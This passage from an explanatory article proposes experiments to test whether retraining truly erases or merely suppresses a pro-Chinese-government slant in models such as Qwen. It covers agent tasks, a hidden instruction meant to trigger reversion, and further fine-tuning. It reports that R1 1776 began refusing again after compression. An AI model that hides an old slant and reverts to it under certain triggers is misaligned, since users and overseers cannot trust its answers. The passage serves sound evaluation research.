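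Long agent tasks are a harder test of the new answers. An agent that searches the web, reads Chinese documents and writes a report may process tens of thousands of words before it finishes. Much of that text may come from state media, and little of it resembles the short questions in a typical retraining set. The official account could return in a phrase such as "Taiwan Province" in a table, even when the user's request wasn't about politics. Hirundo's programming test is a step toward testing such tasks, but it measures a gap in code security rather than pro-government framing.

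The comparison has to use the same agent software for the original and retrained models, because Ozerov's results suggest that such software can itself make Chinese models less pro-government. Researchers could also use his hidden instruction to tell a retrained model that it works for a company in mainland China, and see whether it reverts to the official account.

The most direct test is to train the retrained model again on something unrelated, such as accounting or medical records. Businesses routinely do this kind of training, and CBS News names Airbnb and Uber among the American companies that use Qwen. If the additional training undid Nous Research's changes and the model began referring to vocational centres again, Nous's retraining would have suppressed the old answer without erasing it. If the new answers lasted through several rounds of additional training, erasure would be more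 likely, though strong enough suppression might also last.

The unrelated text should not be ordinary Chinese web pages, because training on those made Llama more favourable to the Chinese government. Researchers should also give the same training to an American model that never had the slant, to check whether it shifts that model's answers too.

A slant that returns after retraining could have come from either pretraining or post-training. The R1 1776 model that refused again after compression had an American base, so the behaviour that returned probably came from post-training. To find out whether the speed of return indicates the source, researchers would need models whose slant has a known origin. They could train one copy of Llama on scripted news and another on example replies, adjust the two until they answered alike, and then retrain both on the same corrections. If further training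 on an unrelated subject, such as accounting, brought the slant back sooner in the first copy than in the second, the same test on Qwen would be evidence about where Qwen's slant came from.
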